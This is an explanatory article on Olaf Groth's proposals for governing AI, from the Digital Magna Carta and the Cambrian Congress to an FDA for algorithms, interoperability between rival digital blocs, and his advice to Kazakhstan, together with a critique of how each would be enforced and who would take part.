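# Olaf Groth's proposals for global AI governance bodies

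## Who is Olaf Groth, and why did he think AI needed a global institution?

Olaf Groth is a German-American strategist who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business and heads Cambrian Futures, a small firm that advises companies, investors and governments on emerging technology. In 2017, six years before the first AI Safety Summit, he and two co-authors began to argue for a charter of rights for the age of AI, the Digital Magna Carta. They soon added a proposal for a permanent global institution in which governments, companies, academics and civil society would negotiate the charter.

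Groth came to AI from international relations and business, not computer science. He wrote his doctoral dissertation at Tufts University's Fletcher School on industrial strategy in Taiwan and South Korea, as he recalls in Discovering Academia's podcast interview *Olaf Groth*. He then worked on strategy and new markets at Vodafone, Boeing and Qualcomm. At the consultancy Monitor Group, he belonged to a unit that practised scenario planning, which means writing out several plausible futures and testing today's plans against each. He began teaching at Hult International Business School in 2012 and joined Haas in 2019. His books include *Solomon's Code* (2018), written with Mark Nitzberg, which sets out the charter proposal at length, and *The Great Remobilization* (2023), on the world economy after the pandemic.

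The proposals are joint work, and nothing in print shows which idea came from whom. Nitzberg is a computer scientist with a Harvard doctorate who has worked at Bell Laboratories, Microsoft and Amazon. According to SCAI's *Mark Nitzberg* (2025), he is the founding executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Mark Esposito, who co-wrote the early essays with Groth and Nitzberg, is a professor of business and economics at Hult and co-founded an AI company, Nexus FrontierTech.

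### Some terms

An arrangement is multilateral when several states act together, usually under a treaty or a UN mandate. It is multi-stakeholder when companies, academics and civil society groups have seats alongside governments. Groth and his co-authors use both words for the body they want because it would include states as well as these other groups.

A binding rule creates a legal duty, while a voluntary one depends on the goodwill of whoever accepts it. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, Klein and Patrick (2024) cite the EU's AI Act, which is binding and carries fines, and the voluntary safeguards that seven leading AI companies agreed with the Biden administration in July 2023.

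The Bretton Woods institutions are the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, which grew out of a 1944 conference in Bretton Woods, New Hampshire. Member governments run both, and a government's votes depend largely on its financial stake, so rich countries have the most influence.

### From machine decisions to a world body

Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito (2017) begin their argument in *A Magna Carta for Inclusivity and Fairness in the Global AI Economy* by observing that machines already choose much of the news people read, the prices they pay and the products they see, and that people rarely notice. The machines make predictions by comparing a person's past behavior with that of similar people, then offer more of the same.

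In *AI isn't just taking away our privacy*, an essay for Quartz, Nitzberg, Groth and Esposito (2017) think the real loss in the AI age is "not privacy, but choice itself". Somebody who watches 1930s films, enjoys swing dancing, has nearly paid off a mortgage and buys deluxe birdseed may end up in a statistical cluster of retired baby boomers. Cruise lines then start writing to them, The Gap stops sending coupons, and they never learn what they no longer see. Data about past behaviour also reveal little about what a person would like to become. For example, an animal lover might want her self-driving car to swerve for a dog, at some risk to herself, but change her mind once she has children.

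These examples are illustrations and do not show that people's choices have narrowed overall. The authors grant that Amazon offers a range no print catalogue could match. Their argument is stronger for decisions that somebody else makes about a person, because a defendant or a job applicant cannot simply go elsewhere. *Rules for Robots*, the longer essay in which Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito first describe the institution, points to courts in Wisconsin and Florida that used predictive software to judge the risk a defendant posed, although the judges could not say what logic had produced a given result. It also cites employers who run video interviews through behavioural analysis.

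Another concern is power, because prediction needs data and a few organisations hold most of it. *Solomon's Code* calls Google, Facebook, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu the "Digital Barons". In a BreakerMag interview, *Controlling Our Data Before It Controls Us* (2018), Groth said that capital and what he called the techno-affluent class would gain from AI, but that it remained to be seen whether labour would. The essays also raise the question of whose interests a system serves, such as whether a healthcare AI built jointly by technology firms, hospital chains and insurers would put the patient or the financial return first.

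A national legislature could handle most of the problems described so far, but Groth and Nitzberg's argument becomes international when they turn to values. In a passage quoted by a blogger in *Solomon's Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg* (2019), they write that conflicts over AI will center on "values, trust and power", and the United States, China and Europe differ on all three. *Comparison of National Strategies to Promote Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a study by Groth, Nitzberg and colleagues for Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation, found that private companies were driving AI in both the United States and China. The US government was deregulating those companies, while the Chinese government was increasing its control over them, and neither gave ethics high priority.

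Continental Europe put more weight on science and the protection of the individual, but it distrusted digital technology and had no companies of comparable reach. According to the study, European ethics would spread more easily with economic power behind them, and Europe's calls for ethical design rarely came with concrete suggestions. Klein and Patrick later used a similar three-way division for internet governance, with a market-driven United States, a state-driven China and a rights-driven EU.

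The contrast is useful but too simple, as examples in *Rules for Robots* show. The essay discusses at length Zhima Credit, a Chinese scheme that rates individuals partly on praise and complaints from others. It explains the scheme's appeal in a country with many counterfeit goods and no established consumer credit ratings, but expresses a fear that it will become a tool of obedience to the state. It also predicted that participation would be compulsory by 2020, which did not happen. Yet the essay shows that democracies score their citizens too, describing street cameras in Los Angeles that put people into police databases because they were near a crime.

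Companies sell AI products worldwide and data move easily between countries, so a national rule can address only part of the problem. A country can end up with technology built on someone else's assumptions about privacy. Groth and colleagues ask, for example, whether Chinese firms might bring rating systems to developing countries that receive Chinese aid.

The argument ends with a complaint about the bodies that already existed. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional association, had drawn up a code of conduct. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit group of scientists and entrepreneurs, had published the Asilomar Principles for AI research. The Partnership on AI, a consortium that included Google, Microsoft, Amnesty International and the American Civil Liberties Union, was writing guidelines, partly to get ahead of legislation. Groth himself contributed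 to the IEEE's ethics initiative, according to Cambrian Futures' *Olaf J Groth, PhD*.

He and his co-authors found that these efforts lacked a global approach to differing values and the right mix of participants. The criticism about participants fits the IEEE better than the Partnership on AI, which already included both companies and their critics. But the Partnership lacked representation from governments and from much of the world outside the United States. Groth and his co-authors concluded from these gaps that the world needs a new charter and a new place to negotiate it.

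### The barons and the king

The three authors compared the agreement they had in mind to Magna Carta. King John of England ruled by *vis et voluntas*, "force and will". Angry barons confronted him in January 1215, and by June they had a charter that limited taxes and feudal payments, made royal decisions more open and gave even serfs some rights. The authors called the intelligent machine "the new potentate" and argued that humanity needs rights to limit its power, as the barons had needed them against the king.

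In his co-written work, Groth calls Magna Carta an imperfect document "teeming with special-interest provisions", but argues that a bargain among the powerful can still grow into something more general. That imperfection is a more serious problem for an AI charter than he allows. If seats at the table go to whoever can afford them, the charter could serve large companies and large states much as the original served landed nobles. *Solomon's Code* even uses the word "barons" for the companies a charter would have to restrain.

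The analogy with Magna Carta breaks down because the barons had force behind them. King John did not want to come to the talks, but the barons had an army and held London. The charter then gave 25 barons the right to seize his castles and lands if he broke his word. Even so, the Pope annulled it within about ten weeks and civil war followed. Magna Carta survived because later governments reissued it.

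Nobody today is in King John's position. A machine cannot sign a charter or forfeit property for breaking it. The companies that build AI and the states that host and use it could sign, but each may gain by holding out while the others comply.

Groth saw one source of leverage in the EU. He told BreakerMag that when a market of 500 million people insists that companies respect its rules, the big internet firms get the signal. The leverage is real, since few companies will give up that many customers. But the EU exercises it through its own law, and it does little about how the American and Chinese governments use AI at home. It is at least as good an argument for strong regional regulators as for a world charter. The same is true of another proposal from that interview, to have sworn experts audit code the way American aviation officials certify aircraft, because one country could set that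 up alone.

Publishers Weekly called the Magna Carta proposal in *Solomon's Code* (2018) noble, "if perhaps overly idealistic". The best reason to agree is that the proposal has no way to secure compliance.

### A new institution, or better coordination?

The 2017 essay contains nearly all the worries about choice, bias and corporate motives that reappear in *Rules for Robots*, often in the same words, but it ends by proposing only a charter. So those worries do not by themselves lead to a world body. The case for an institution has to rest on the later steps in the argument, which concern borders, clashing values and the gaps in existing initiatives.

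Countries need to talk because their values clash, but the same clash may keep them from ever agreeing on a single text. Klein and Patrick draw the opposite conclusion from much the same facts. They expect a "regime complex", a set of overlapping bodies with different members and no central authority. They argue that some tasks need every country, while others need a few like-minded countries or the participation of companies, and that binding treaties on many AI questions will be out of reach for years. Separate bodies can at least start with voluntary commitments.

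Groth and his co-authors anticipated part of this. They warned that without an open global forum, countries would form clubs with parallel institutions, and they cited the Beijing-based Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank as a precedent. Klein and Patrick concede that overlapping bodies leave gaps, duplicate work, and let dissatisfied governments choose the forum that suits them.

The premises in that exchange make a good case for a standing forum that includes China and the developing world and requires companies to answer questions, but they do not show that the forum needs a new organisation to host it. The authors reject the Bretton Woods institutions because those bodies cannot offer cheap, partly digital participation or a proper voice for countries such as India and Nigeria. That objection to two financial institutions does not rule out using another international body. The authors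 partly accept this, since they allow that their institution might operate under the United Nations.

Why AI needed a global institution also depends on which harms the institution should prevent. From 2017 to 2019, Groth and his co-authors worried much more about threats to choice and privacy, bias, and concentrated power than about people losing control of advanced AI. *Rules for Robots* says machines are "decades away" from the brain's intuitive ability to project, but warns against assuming that they could never develop similar skills. Only one of the nine questions they set for the charter and its congress mentions the "containment" of AI, and it mentions humane use in the same sentence. In an endorsement in Simon & Schuster's *Solomon's Code*, the Berkeley roboticist Ken Goldberg praised the book's scepticism about "singularity sensationalism". The singularity is the idea that machine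 intelligence will advance beyond human understanding.

Later proposals often start from the risk of catastrophe. In spring 2023 three founders of OpenAI suggested a body for superintelligence similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Bayer (2025), in *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes*, proposes a new body led by the EU whose core mission is to prevent catastrophe, including threats to humanity's existence. An organisation of that kind needs inspectors and access to the most advanced systems. Groth and his co-authors wanted a congress because they were trying to settle how much of a person's life a machine should decide.

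## What would the charter and the congress do, and who would take part?

The proposal grew in stages. In their 2017 essay for the Drucker Forum, a yearly management conference in Vienna, Groth and colleagues asked only for a charter. It would set out rights, responsibilities and rules of accountability for the areas where AI affects human life. They named no drafters and listed no rights, though they did ask whether machines would respect "our rights to free will and self-reinvention". Without a charter, they argued, people would not trust AI enough for society to gain from it. The argument appears again in each later essay, alongside the remark that nobody should try to put the genie back in the bottle.

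*Rules for Robots*, which probably dates from early 2018, added the institution and gave it two jobs. A central team would track and analyse AI developments around the world (the think-tank function), and members would discuss those developments in public meetings of the whole body (the congress function). Governments, companies, academics and non-governmental organisations would negotiate the charter together. The congress should aim for rules that promote both innovation and equity, so that every side has a reason to stay.

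In October 2018, Groth, Nitzberg and Esposito published a shorter version, *AI & Global Governance* (2018), with the United Nations University, the UN's research arm. *AI & Global Governance* kept both functions and added that participants would have to recognise that innovation, openness and equity outweigh "issues of sovereignty and national interests". The same month, Groth's firm posted a summary of his TEDx talk, *Human Values & Power in a World of Artificial Intelligence* (Groth, 2018), which went further. Groth wanted the institution to govern AI "within and across borders", which would give an international body a say over how a country's own courts, police and employers use it.

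These versions differ on what comes first. In the talk, an institution organises a congress that negotiates the charter, whereas in the UN University essay the charter founds the institution. Diplomats usually solve this problem with a one-off conference. At Bretton Woods, delegates from 44 governments wrote the rules for the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank before either existed. Groth and his co-authors may have had something similar in mind, since the last item on their agenda for the congress is what kind of permanent institution the world needs, but they do not say who would convene the congress.

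*Solomon's Code* added enforcement to the proposals. Its closing chapter discusses how countries might set up a body with a "mutually accepted verification and enforcement capacity", according to the blog summary *Solomon's Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg*. By the following summer, Groth was calling the assembly a "Cambrian Congress". In Tufts Now's podcast *Tell Me More* (2019), he advised students to imagine the world they want in 2035 and work backwards from it. He said they should get together in this "multi-stakeholder forum" and draw up a digital Magna Carta and the governance regimes to go with it. The word "Cambrian" also appears in the name of Groth's firm and in the book's label for the United States and China, the "Cambrian Countries".

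### The reasons for the design

The authors never choose between an independent institution and one under the United Nations. In the book they want a "new governance" model aligned with the UN or the World Trade Organization (WTO), which could be either. The choice matters because almost every state already belongs to the UN, but companies and charities have no vote in its General Assembly, and getting all its members to agree is very hard. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI*, reports that Annalena Baerbock, then the Assembly's president, called agreement among 193 states "almost impossible". An independent body could give companies a vote from the start, but it would have to persuade each government to join, and the governments whose companies lead in AI could decline.

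Groth thought that political institutions were poorly equipped to scrutinise software. He told BreakerMag that the politicians who questioned Mark Zuckerberg in the US Congress and the European Parliament had given an "abysmal" performance. He said they did not know the difference between the application layer, which users see, and middleware, the software that connects applications to the systems beneath, and that they could not exercise power without understanding where in the technology it lay. He suggested that legislatures hire more advisers who know the technical language.

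Groth and colleagues want the new institution to have staff who can keep pace with corporations and research laboratories. They admit that this is "no mean feat" when global internet companies pay AI specialists several million dollars a year, but they offer no plan for competing with those salaries. A public body could borrow engineers from industry, as regulators sometimes do, but those engineers would then be analysing the products of companies they expected to return to.

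Meetings would be partly in person and partly online, to make taking part cheaper and speed up discussion. This would help a small charity in Lagos that cannot afford to fly people to Geneva several times a year. But a delegation also needs someone who can read a technical draft before the session and spot its problems, and large companies have many more such people than small charities do.

Groth and his co-authors want China, India, Russia and Nigeria to have a "formative voice", which implies a part in drafting the rules as well as the chance to sign them. Their reason is that these countries are already taking decisive steps to shape the digital future. One example is Touchabl, a Nigerian application meant to let even people who cannot read take part in the digital economy. A delegate thinking of that use may care more about access to AI than about limits on it. Most of the charter's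 agenda, by contrast, comes from the worry that machines already hold too much information about people and make too many of their decisions. A real voice for Nigeria could therefore change the charter's focus, and Groth and his co-authors say that nobody should fear such openness.

They also favored openness because they feared that excluded countries would form rival clubs, as they thought had happened with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Beijing. They believed such clubs would work especially badly for AI because the technology and its data cross borders easily.

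The bank is a better example of the problem's cause than of its harm. China had long had a smaller say in the IMF and the World Bank than its economy would justify, and in the new bank it holds more than a quarter of the votes, enough to block the most important decisions. But Germany, France and Britain joined at the beginning, more than 100 countries have now been admitted, and the bank has financed many projects jointly with the World Bank, although the United States stayed out. The precedent suggests that a second institution can work alongside the first, at least when both lend for roads and power stations. Two incompatible sets of rules for the same software would probably cause more difficulty.

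### The nine questions

*Rules for Robots* lists nine questions for the charter and its congress to settle in the "medium term". Three concern the individual. The first is what role human choice should play when people use AI, and how a society should balance choice and privacy against its own needs. The second is what should happen to people who decide against using AI. The third is how far rules should contain AI or define humane and nature-friendly uses of it.

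Another question is how far AI should support elections, opinion-forming, education and upbringing, and how to prevent harmful uses there. A further question is how to counter falsified data and discrimination against people in data sets. The economic questions are how much weight social benefits should carry in funding or evaluating an AI project, and how to train employees for new work as automation spreads. The remaining two are how AI could help the different groups keep talking to one another, and what permanent institution should provide foresight, debate and governance.

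The list of nine omits weapons and the concentration of data in a few companies. Yet the authors worried about data concentration in the book and in interviews, and Groth told Tufts Now that even harmless applications could turn into tools of surveillance or war. The authors present the list as incomplete, so a congress could add both subjects. Still, the most powerful participants would have the most to lose on these subjects, and an agenda without them is easier to accept.

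The UN University essay lists only five questions. Groth and colleagues kept the questions about elections, discriminatory data and the choice of institution, and restated the tension between machine and human decisions. They dropped the questions about retraining, containment and people who decide against AI. Groth was evidently still interested in the last question, because a week later BreakerMag published the interview in which he said that people need "opt-out buttons" to keep their human agency.

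### A hypothetical case: opting out of an AI job interview

Groth and his co-authors never take a question through the whole process, so the following case is invented, though it starts from a practice they describe. Employers such as Unilever and Vodafone were using services that analyse video interviews and score each candidate's behaviour. Groth and his co-authors thought this could help people whose CVs look unglamorous, including members of minorities whom recruiters overlook, but they also feared that it would make workforces too uniform. Suppose an applicant would rather have a human interviewer, and the congress takes up her case.

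The central team would find out how many employers use such software, how often it rejects good candidates, and what a human alternative costs. To do this well, it would need the scoring models, which vendors have strong reasons to keep secret. Groth's idea of auditors who examine code under strict nondisclosure might help. But the congress is supposed to debate in public, so someone would have to decide how much the auditors could tell it. The authors do not say who, or whether the team could demand any data.

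In a plenary debate, employers might argue that human interviewers have biases too, and that candidates are easier to compare when they all take the same test. A workers' group might reply that an opt-out is useless if applicants who use it lose their chance at the job. Some governments would object to the principle of an opt-out. Groth told Tufts Now that the Chinese authorities publicise the penalties for a low social credit score because they want to enforce stability, and such a scheme would lose its purpose if citizens could leave it. The essays contain no procedure for putting a subject on the agenda or ending a deadlocked debate.

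Delegates drafting the charter might settle on a sentence such as "Anyone may ask for a human decision about their employment, and must not suffer for asking." They would then have to decide how far the principle extends. A person whose face is recorded by a street camera has no way to opt out. A defendant who could refuse a risk assessment might do so only when she expected a bad score. The word "actors" in the essays' question is also unclear, because it could cover a company or a whole country that wants to do without AI. The essays do not settle whether the text would need a majority or unanimity, whether a state could exempt itself from one clause, or whether the charter would have legal force.

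**National adoption.** Each country would presumably pass a law and appoint a regulator to apply it. The European Union already had such a law. Since May 2018, its General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to purely automated decisions that significantly affect them. When BreakerMag asked whether consumers would be able to opt out in future, Groth pointed to that regulation as a potentially fairer model. A charter would therefore add little for an applicant in Berlin and could help most in a country with no such law, but the proposal includes no deadline, reporting duty or complaints procedure that would push a reluctant government to pass one.

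### Who would choose, vote and pay?

In his TEDx talk, Groth called the congress "representative" without saying whom the delegates would represent or who would choose them. An authoritarian state could send its own officials as civil society delegates if governments chose everyone, while letting organisations choose themselves would favour the well-funded ones. Since 1919, the International Labour Organization has used a compromise in which each country sends four delegates, two for the government, one for employers and one for workers, who each vote separately. Something similar might work for AI, but it is less obvious who would speak for people whom an algorithm has scored, since they have no trade union and often do not know about it.

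The authors do not discuss how to weight votes either, and each simple rule conflicts with something they want. One vote per state would give India the same number of votes as Barbados, and companies and academics none. Votes in proportion to money would bring back what they dislike about the Bretton Woods institutions. Votes by population would give China and India more than a third of the total, which the United States would be unlikely to accept.

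The proposals also don't specify a budget. Digital sessions would save money, but a staff able to match those of the big laboratories would be expensive, and the participants best able to pay are rich governments and the technology companies. Relying heavily on either group would give it influence regardless of the voting rules.

Groth and his co-authors knew from the Partnership on AI that companies might try to write their own rules, so they propose that companies negotiate openly, in front of governments and campaigners, in a "culture of good faith collaboration". Publicity makes it harder to slip in a self-serving clause, but it helps less when the clause is technical and only the companies' engineers understand what it would do. This is another reason the institution's own staff matter so much. The authors suggest no rule on conflicts of interest and no limit on corporate seats.

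They say more about why states should accept limits on their sovereignty. They argue that AI crosses borders, that people will not trust it without common rules, and that the alternative is a world of competing clubs. These are reasons for states collectively to want an agreement, but a single government may still do better by letting the others accept the limits while it carries on as before. According to the summary in *Solomon's Code by Olaf Groth and Mark Nitzberg*, the book describes the struggle over data and AI as a new arms race and quotes Vladimir Putin's remark that the country that leads on AI "will become the ruler of the world". A leader who believes that will want proof that rivals are keeping the rules before accepting any limits.

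### How would anyone enforce it?

Groth and Nitzberg looked at four existing arrangements for lessons about enforcement. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. Its members later added a fund to help poorer countries comply. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons sends inspectors to chemical plants. Under the Paris Agreement on climate change, governments set their own targets and face no penalty for missing them. The UN Global Compact asks companies to sign up to ten principles and report on their progress each year, and expels those that fail to report.

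The Montreal Protocol offers the best model for dealing with governments that refuse to join, because it made staying out costly and joining affordable. Groth and Nitzberg did not follow it closely, preferring a body whose authority would rest on how many groups it included and how sound its standards were. That sounds more like the Global Compact, and it fits poorly with the enforcement capacity they call for in the same chapter. Good standards can persuade people who are already willing to listen, but they are unlikely to stop a government that scores its citizens to keep order.

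Groth also gave strong reasons to expect that inspection would be difficult. He told Tufts Now that AI and data are "much more tricky and potentially much more dangerous" than nuclear or other physical arms. The same application can do good or harm, its workings are hidden, and one push of a button can spread it to a billion households. Inspectors can trace centrifuges more easily than algorithms. This is less true of the largest AI models, because training them takes enormous data centres that are hard to hide. But the charter deals mostly with hiring, pricing, policing and credit, and software for these can run on ordinary servers.

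Groth's code auditors could check some of it if companies or governments let them in, but the institution would need a way to penalize those that refused. Alignment with the WTO might provide one, since a country that wins a trade dispute there can get permission to retaliate with tariffs. Governments would first have to agree that breaking the AI charter was a trade matter, and then accept rulings against themselves. The WTO's own appeals body stopped working in December 2019 because the United States, unhappy with its rulings, had blocked the appointment of new judges.

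## How did Groth's proposals change after 2019?

In the summer of 2019, when Groth was still urging students to meet in a Cambrian Congress, he and Nitzberg published a more practical idea in the magazine *Wired*. They wanted an agency to test influential algorithms before release, much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires trials of new medicines. Groth had already raised the idea in an interview that January. Over the following years, he turned from a single world body to how rival powers might cooperate on particular problems.

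### Drug trials for algorithms

Nitzberg and Groth blamed news feeds and bots for a rise in political radicalism, according to CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019). The feeds use reinforcement learning, which means they learn by trial and error which stories get the response the company wants. Bots then amplify targeted messages. Because such systems can change what people want, Nitzberg and Groth proposed that an agency like the FDA organise "digital-clinical trials" of the systems' effects on society before companies use them on billions of people.

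This went further than the 2017 essays, whose main concern was options that people never see. A person whose preferences have shifted may choose freely among all the options and still end up where the algorithm led her. The opt-out buttons that Groth recommended in 2018 would help her little, because she would see no reason to press one.

In such a trial, the agency might give a new ranking system to 50,000 randomly chosen volunteers, leave another 50,000 on the old one, and compare their political views six months later. Since the groups were chosen at random, a clear difference between them would suggest that the algorithm caused it. But people in the two groups talk to each other, so users of the old system might still read posts that the new one had made popular. Unlike a pill, an adaptive system also changes after approval because it keeps learning, so the agency would have to keep testing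 it.

Researchers working with Meta ran a similar experiment during the 2020 US election. They switched a random group of Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and found no significant change in how polarised their views were. The experiment showed that such trials are possible and gave some reason to doubt that ranking algorithms alone were radicalising people, but it could not show what would happen if everybody's feed changed at once.

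An FDA for algorithms, like the code audits Groth proposed in 2018, would not need a treaty. Its scope would also be narrower than the charter's, because regulators can use trials to measure a product's effects on people, but not to decide how much of people's lives a machine should control. Groth was promoting both ideas that summer, so he probably saw the agency as an addition to the congress.

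### Interoperability before alignment

A clearer change came in December 2021, in an essay Groth wrote with Josh Entsminger, a doctoral student at University College London, Mark Esposito, and the business professor Terence Tse. Project Syndicate distributed it to newspapers, and the Jamaica Gleaner ran it as *Imagining a global digital order* (2021). The essay starts from the same split between the United States, China and the EU as Groth's earlier work, and adds that each power exports its model of digital capitalism to developing countries. It warns of a "splinternet" in which people in separate information spaces no longer agree on basic facts. It also warns that a government can now build a system of surveillance and social control by "assembling the right apps".

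In 2018 Groth had proposed a common charter to address that split. The 2021 essay proposes much less. A better digital order "need not be about achieving full alignment between the three models", and what matters in the short run is "a certain degree of interoperability in areas that touch on global challenges". Interoperability means that different systems can work together without becoming identical. The essay defends this lower ambition as realistic, since competition over data, hardware and platforms will weigh on any multilateral negotiation.

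They see some common ground in all three powers' efforts to rein in large platforms. President Biden had appointed critics of the industry to regulatory posts, China had passed a personal data law and begun an antitrust campaign, and the EU was extending its own rules. The three have less in common than these measures suggest, because a government can discipline technology companies to protect their users or to strengthen its own control over companies and users alike.

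One of the essay's examples of fragmentation works better as an example of interoperability. The essay criticizes China, India and Europe for each building a satellite navigation system instead of sharing one. But an ordinary smartphone combines signals from several of these systems to get a more accurate position. The systems' owners had to agree only on technical matters such as frequencies, not on a political model.

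A Jamaica Gleaner article said that two years of COVID-19 should have taught every major power to share "certain kinds of data freely", but it did not describe how. If a new virus appeared, governments under a charter would first have to agree on what a state may do to the people it is trying to protect. During the pandemic, Chinese health codes determined who could enter a building or board a train, while Germany's contact-tracing app kept its records on users' own phones. Delegates could argue for years over which of these approaches a charter should allow.

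Interoperability avoids that argument because each country keeps its own rules on patient and phone data. Laboratories exchange only the virus's genetic sequence, case numbers, dates and places, in a common format. This is roughly what happened in January 2020, when Chinese scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus and vaccine developers abroad began work within days. But a common format does not help when a government wants to withhold data, and the authorities ordered the Shanghai laboratory to close for "rectification" the day after it released the genome.

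The looser approach also gives up the protection that a charter was supposed to provide for people subject to automated decisions, which mattered a great deal to Groth in 2018. Countries can exchange virus sequences even while one of them uses its health app to keep protesters at home. Groth and his 2021 co-authors clearly dislike digital authoritarianism, but interoperability on shared problems does little to restrain it.

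They still favored negotiation among states, however. According to Project Syndicate's summary of the essay, a multilateral process is needed to stop regulation from fragmenting. Groth's next report, *The Emerging Global Data Economy* (2022), written with Straube and Moring, addressed a smaller group. It urged leaders in government, business and civil society "on both sides of the Atlantic" to agree on objectives for data.

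### Europe's rules and a body that exists

In 2018 Groth offered the EU's data protection law as a possible model, but by 2023, when generative AI had made regulation urgent, he was less enthusiastic about the EU. In Neuroscience Of's *The Challenge of Generative AI Regulation*, he called its effort to protect individual dignity laudable and "a partial success", but he thought that blanket rules were stifling small innovators in an already badly fragmented market. He told Discovering Academia in 2024 that the AI Act was less flawed than the data protection law but still needed significant improvement, and by 2025 he was saying that Europe had overregulated. The same objection could apply to national laws based on his charter.

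In 2023 he also called for "international digital property rights protection", to create trust and so free up data for use. He did not define these rights, but they might let a person or a company license data, set conditions and demand payment. They would be quite different from a charter's protections, because owners can sell property, and people short of money may be the first to sell their privacy. Groth also had a commercial interest in the subject. He told Discovering Academia that his design studio, Cambrian Labs, had filed eight patents and that its areas of work included privacy computing, which lets software analyse data without exposing it.

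He expected companies to regulate themselves in some matters and countries or regions to act in others, and he said that "some of this will have to be global". He did not say which matters belonged at which level. He insisted that global regulation had to include China, which he called too big and too different not to engage.

Groth pointed to the AI Governance Alliance as a way to bring people together. The World Economic Forum, the Geneva-based organisation that holds the annual meeting in Davos, launched the Alliance in 2023. Groth took part in it and described its convening body as a think tank that brings together policymakers, entrepreneurs, executives, activists and the media. That is close to what he had wanted from the congress, although he mentioned neither the congress nor the charter in the interview.

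Details that Cathy Li, who runs the Alliance, gave in The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* weaken the resemblance. The Alliance had more than 390 member organisations, including OpenAI and other AI companies, and the Forum had also invited over 30 governments, academics and civil society. One white paper on governing generative AI drew on 110 working group members from 27 countries and more than 700 written comments.

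| | Cambrian Congress (proposed) | AI Governance Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Governments, companies, academics and civil society, with an early say for countries such as India and Nigeria | Organisations that belong to the Forum, plus invited governments, academics and civil society |
| Mandate | Track AI, debate it in public and negotiate a charter | Study AI, share knowledge and encourage responsible use |
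| Power | Wide membership and sound standards, with some capacity for verification and enforcement | Advice, mostly in white papers and guidance |

Li told The Innovator that a company has to join the Forum to join the Alliance, a requirement that favours organisations that can pay. She also encouraged government officials to take part, because a new technology usually leaves them in an "information black box" for six to twelve months. Their participation would help with the technical ignorance that Groth had complained of in politicians. It also means officials learn about AI partly from the companies they may later have to regulate, and the Alliance has no equivalent of the independent staff he wanted for the congress. The Alliance can bring people together without settling who makes decisions, which has probably made it easier to set up.

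### From feared clubs to expected clubs

By 2023 Groth expected the world to divide into the rival clubs he had warned against in 2018. In The Innovator's *Interview Of The Week* in June 2023, he predicted a "G2+X world" led by the United States and China, with India or Europe perhaps following. Countries such as Brazil and Turkey would switch clubs "on an issue-by-issue basis".

The interview introduced *The Great Remobilization*, Groth's book with Esposito and Tse. According to Cambrian Futures' summary, the three wanted to design a smarter "operating system" for the world, and the book offers guidance for countries, organisations and individuals, and for a new kind of leader. The summary mentions no new global institution.

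Groth explained the change most fully to Discovering Academia. He still believed that more global integration was better, but "that's not the reality we live in", and he did not expect it for ten years or more. He expected clubs to form around issues such as trade, migration and nuclear non-proliferation. An early example, he said, was the EU's import charges on carbon-heavy goods, which work because exporters want access to a huge market.

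He thought that people retreat into clubs because they believe elites have taken most of the gains from globalisation, and that support for integration would return if governments spread those gains more widely. This makes a global order for AI depend on wages, housing and migration policy, which no AI institution could control.

He also wanted the United States and China to start with problems they share, and his main example was climate change. He praised Biden and Xi Jinping for agreeing to what he called a joint commission on AI, calling it "a good first step". (The agreement led to a dialogue between officials, who met in Geneva in May 2024.) He argued that joint work builds personal trust, as it once had between American and Chinese military officers who could telephone each other after an incident. In his view, Washington could cooperate in this way and still keep its AI chips out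 of Chinese weapons.

Groth supported this with the example of a space station that Americans and Russians ran together, which he placed in the Cold War. The International Space Station was built after the Soviet Union collapsed, so it is weaker evidence that active rivals can cooperate. The Apollo–Soyuz docking of 1975 would have been a better example, but it was a single mission, and relations still worsened a few years later.

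In the same interview, Groth said that AI posed "some existential threats", a concern that had hardly featured in his proposals before 2020. He opposed slowing AI in general but said that "we do need to slow things down" where such threats arise. He did not propose an international body for these threats, which seem to need one more urgently than most of the problems on his original list.

His forecasts then grew gloomier. In 2025 he told Capgemini, a consulting company, that global regulation required collaboration with China and might take "five years or more". He also expected a push for global data accords. In a December interview with Katsikidis (2025), *Olaf Groth we may see the first autonomous robots in 2026*, he predicted two spheres of influence with clashing technical standards. He said the spheres could coexist for several decades, perhaps as many as seven.

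Neutral countries in Central Asia, the Middle East, Africa and Latin America would link the two, and diplomats would need to understand both AI and traditional power politics. He called this "geotechnological diplomacy". He told Katsikidis that software might help carry out and verify agreements between states. It could confirm the transfer of a declared dataset, for example, but it would not find a system that a government had never declared.

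### Advising a country in the middle

Groth has had a chance to try out this diplomacy in Kazakhstan, where he joined the president's AI Development Council, a national advisory body, in 2025. He also holds an honorary professorship at Universiti Teknologi Malaysia.

At the council's first meeting, Groth recommended linking Kazakh computing centres to partners in Europe, the United States, the Gulf or China. San Mateo Daily Journal's *A WORLD-RENOWNED STRATEGIST, OLAF GROTH, MAPS HOW THE COUNTRY CAN LEAD*, which describes the speech, also promotes a Kazakh financial company, so it is not neutral, but the advice fits his other statements. In 2026 he described Kazakhstan as a bridge that should do more than balance the larger powers, and India as a "third pole" in the AI economy with the Global South behind it, according to Cambrian Futures' *Commentary on the most urgent emerging tech and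 geotech news*.

The Kazakh government has since behaved much as his theory of clubs would predict. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-backed initiative on AI infrastructure and manufacturing, according to the Government of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Joins the Pax Silica Initiative to Develop AI Infrastructure* (2026). It is also a founding member of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched, and has offered to host its first meeting, according to Akorda, the Kazakh president's website.

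In 2018 Groth wanted countries outside the great powers to help write common rules. His advice to Kazakhstan offers another way to gain influence, by becoming useful to several blocs at once. That may work for a country with uranium, minerals and a central position on trade routes. A poorer country with less to trade would have a greater need for a guaranteed seat in a congress.

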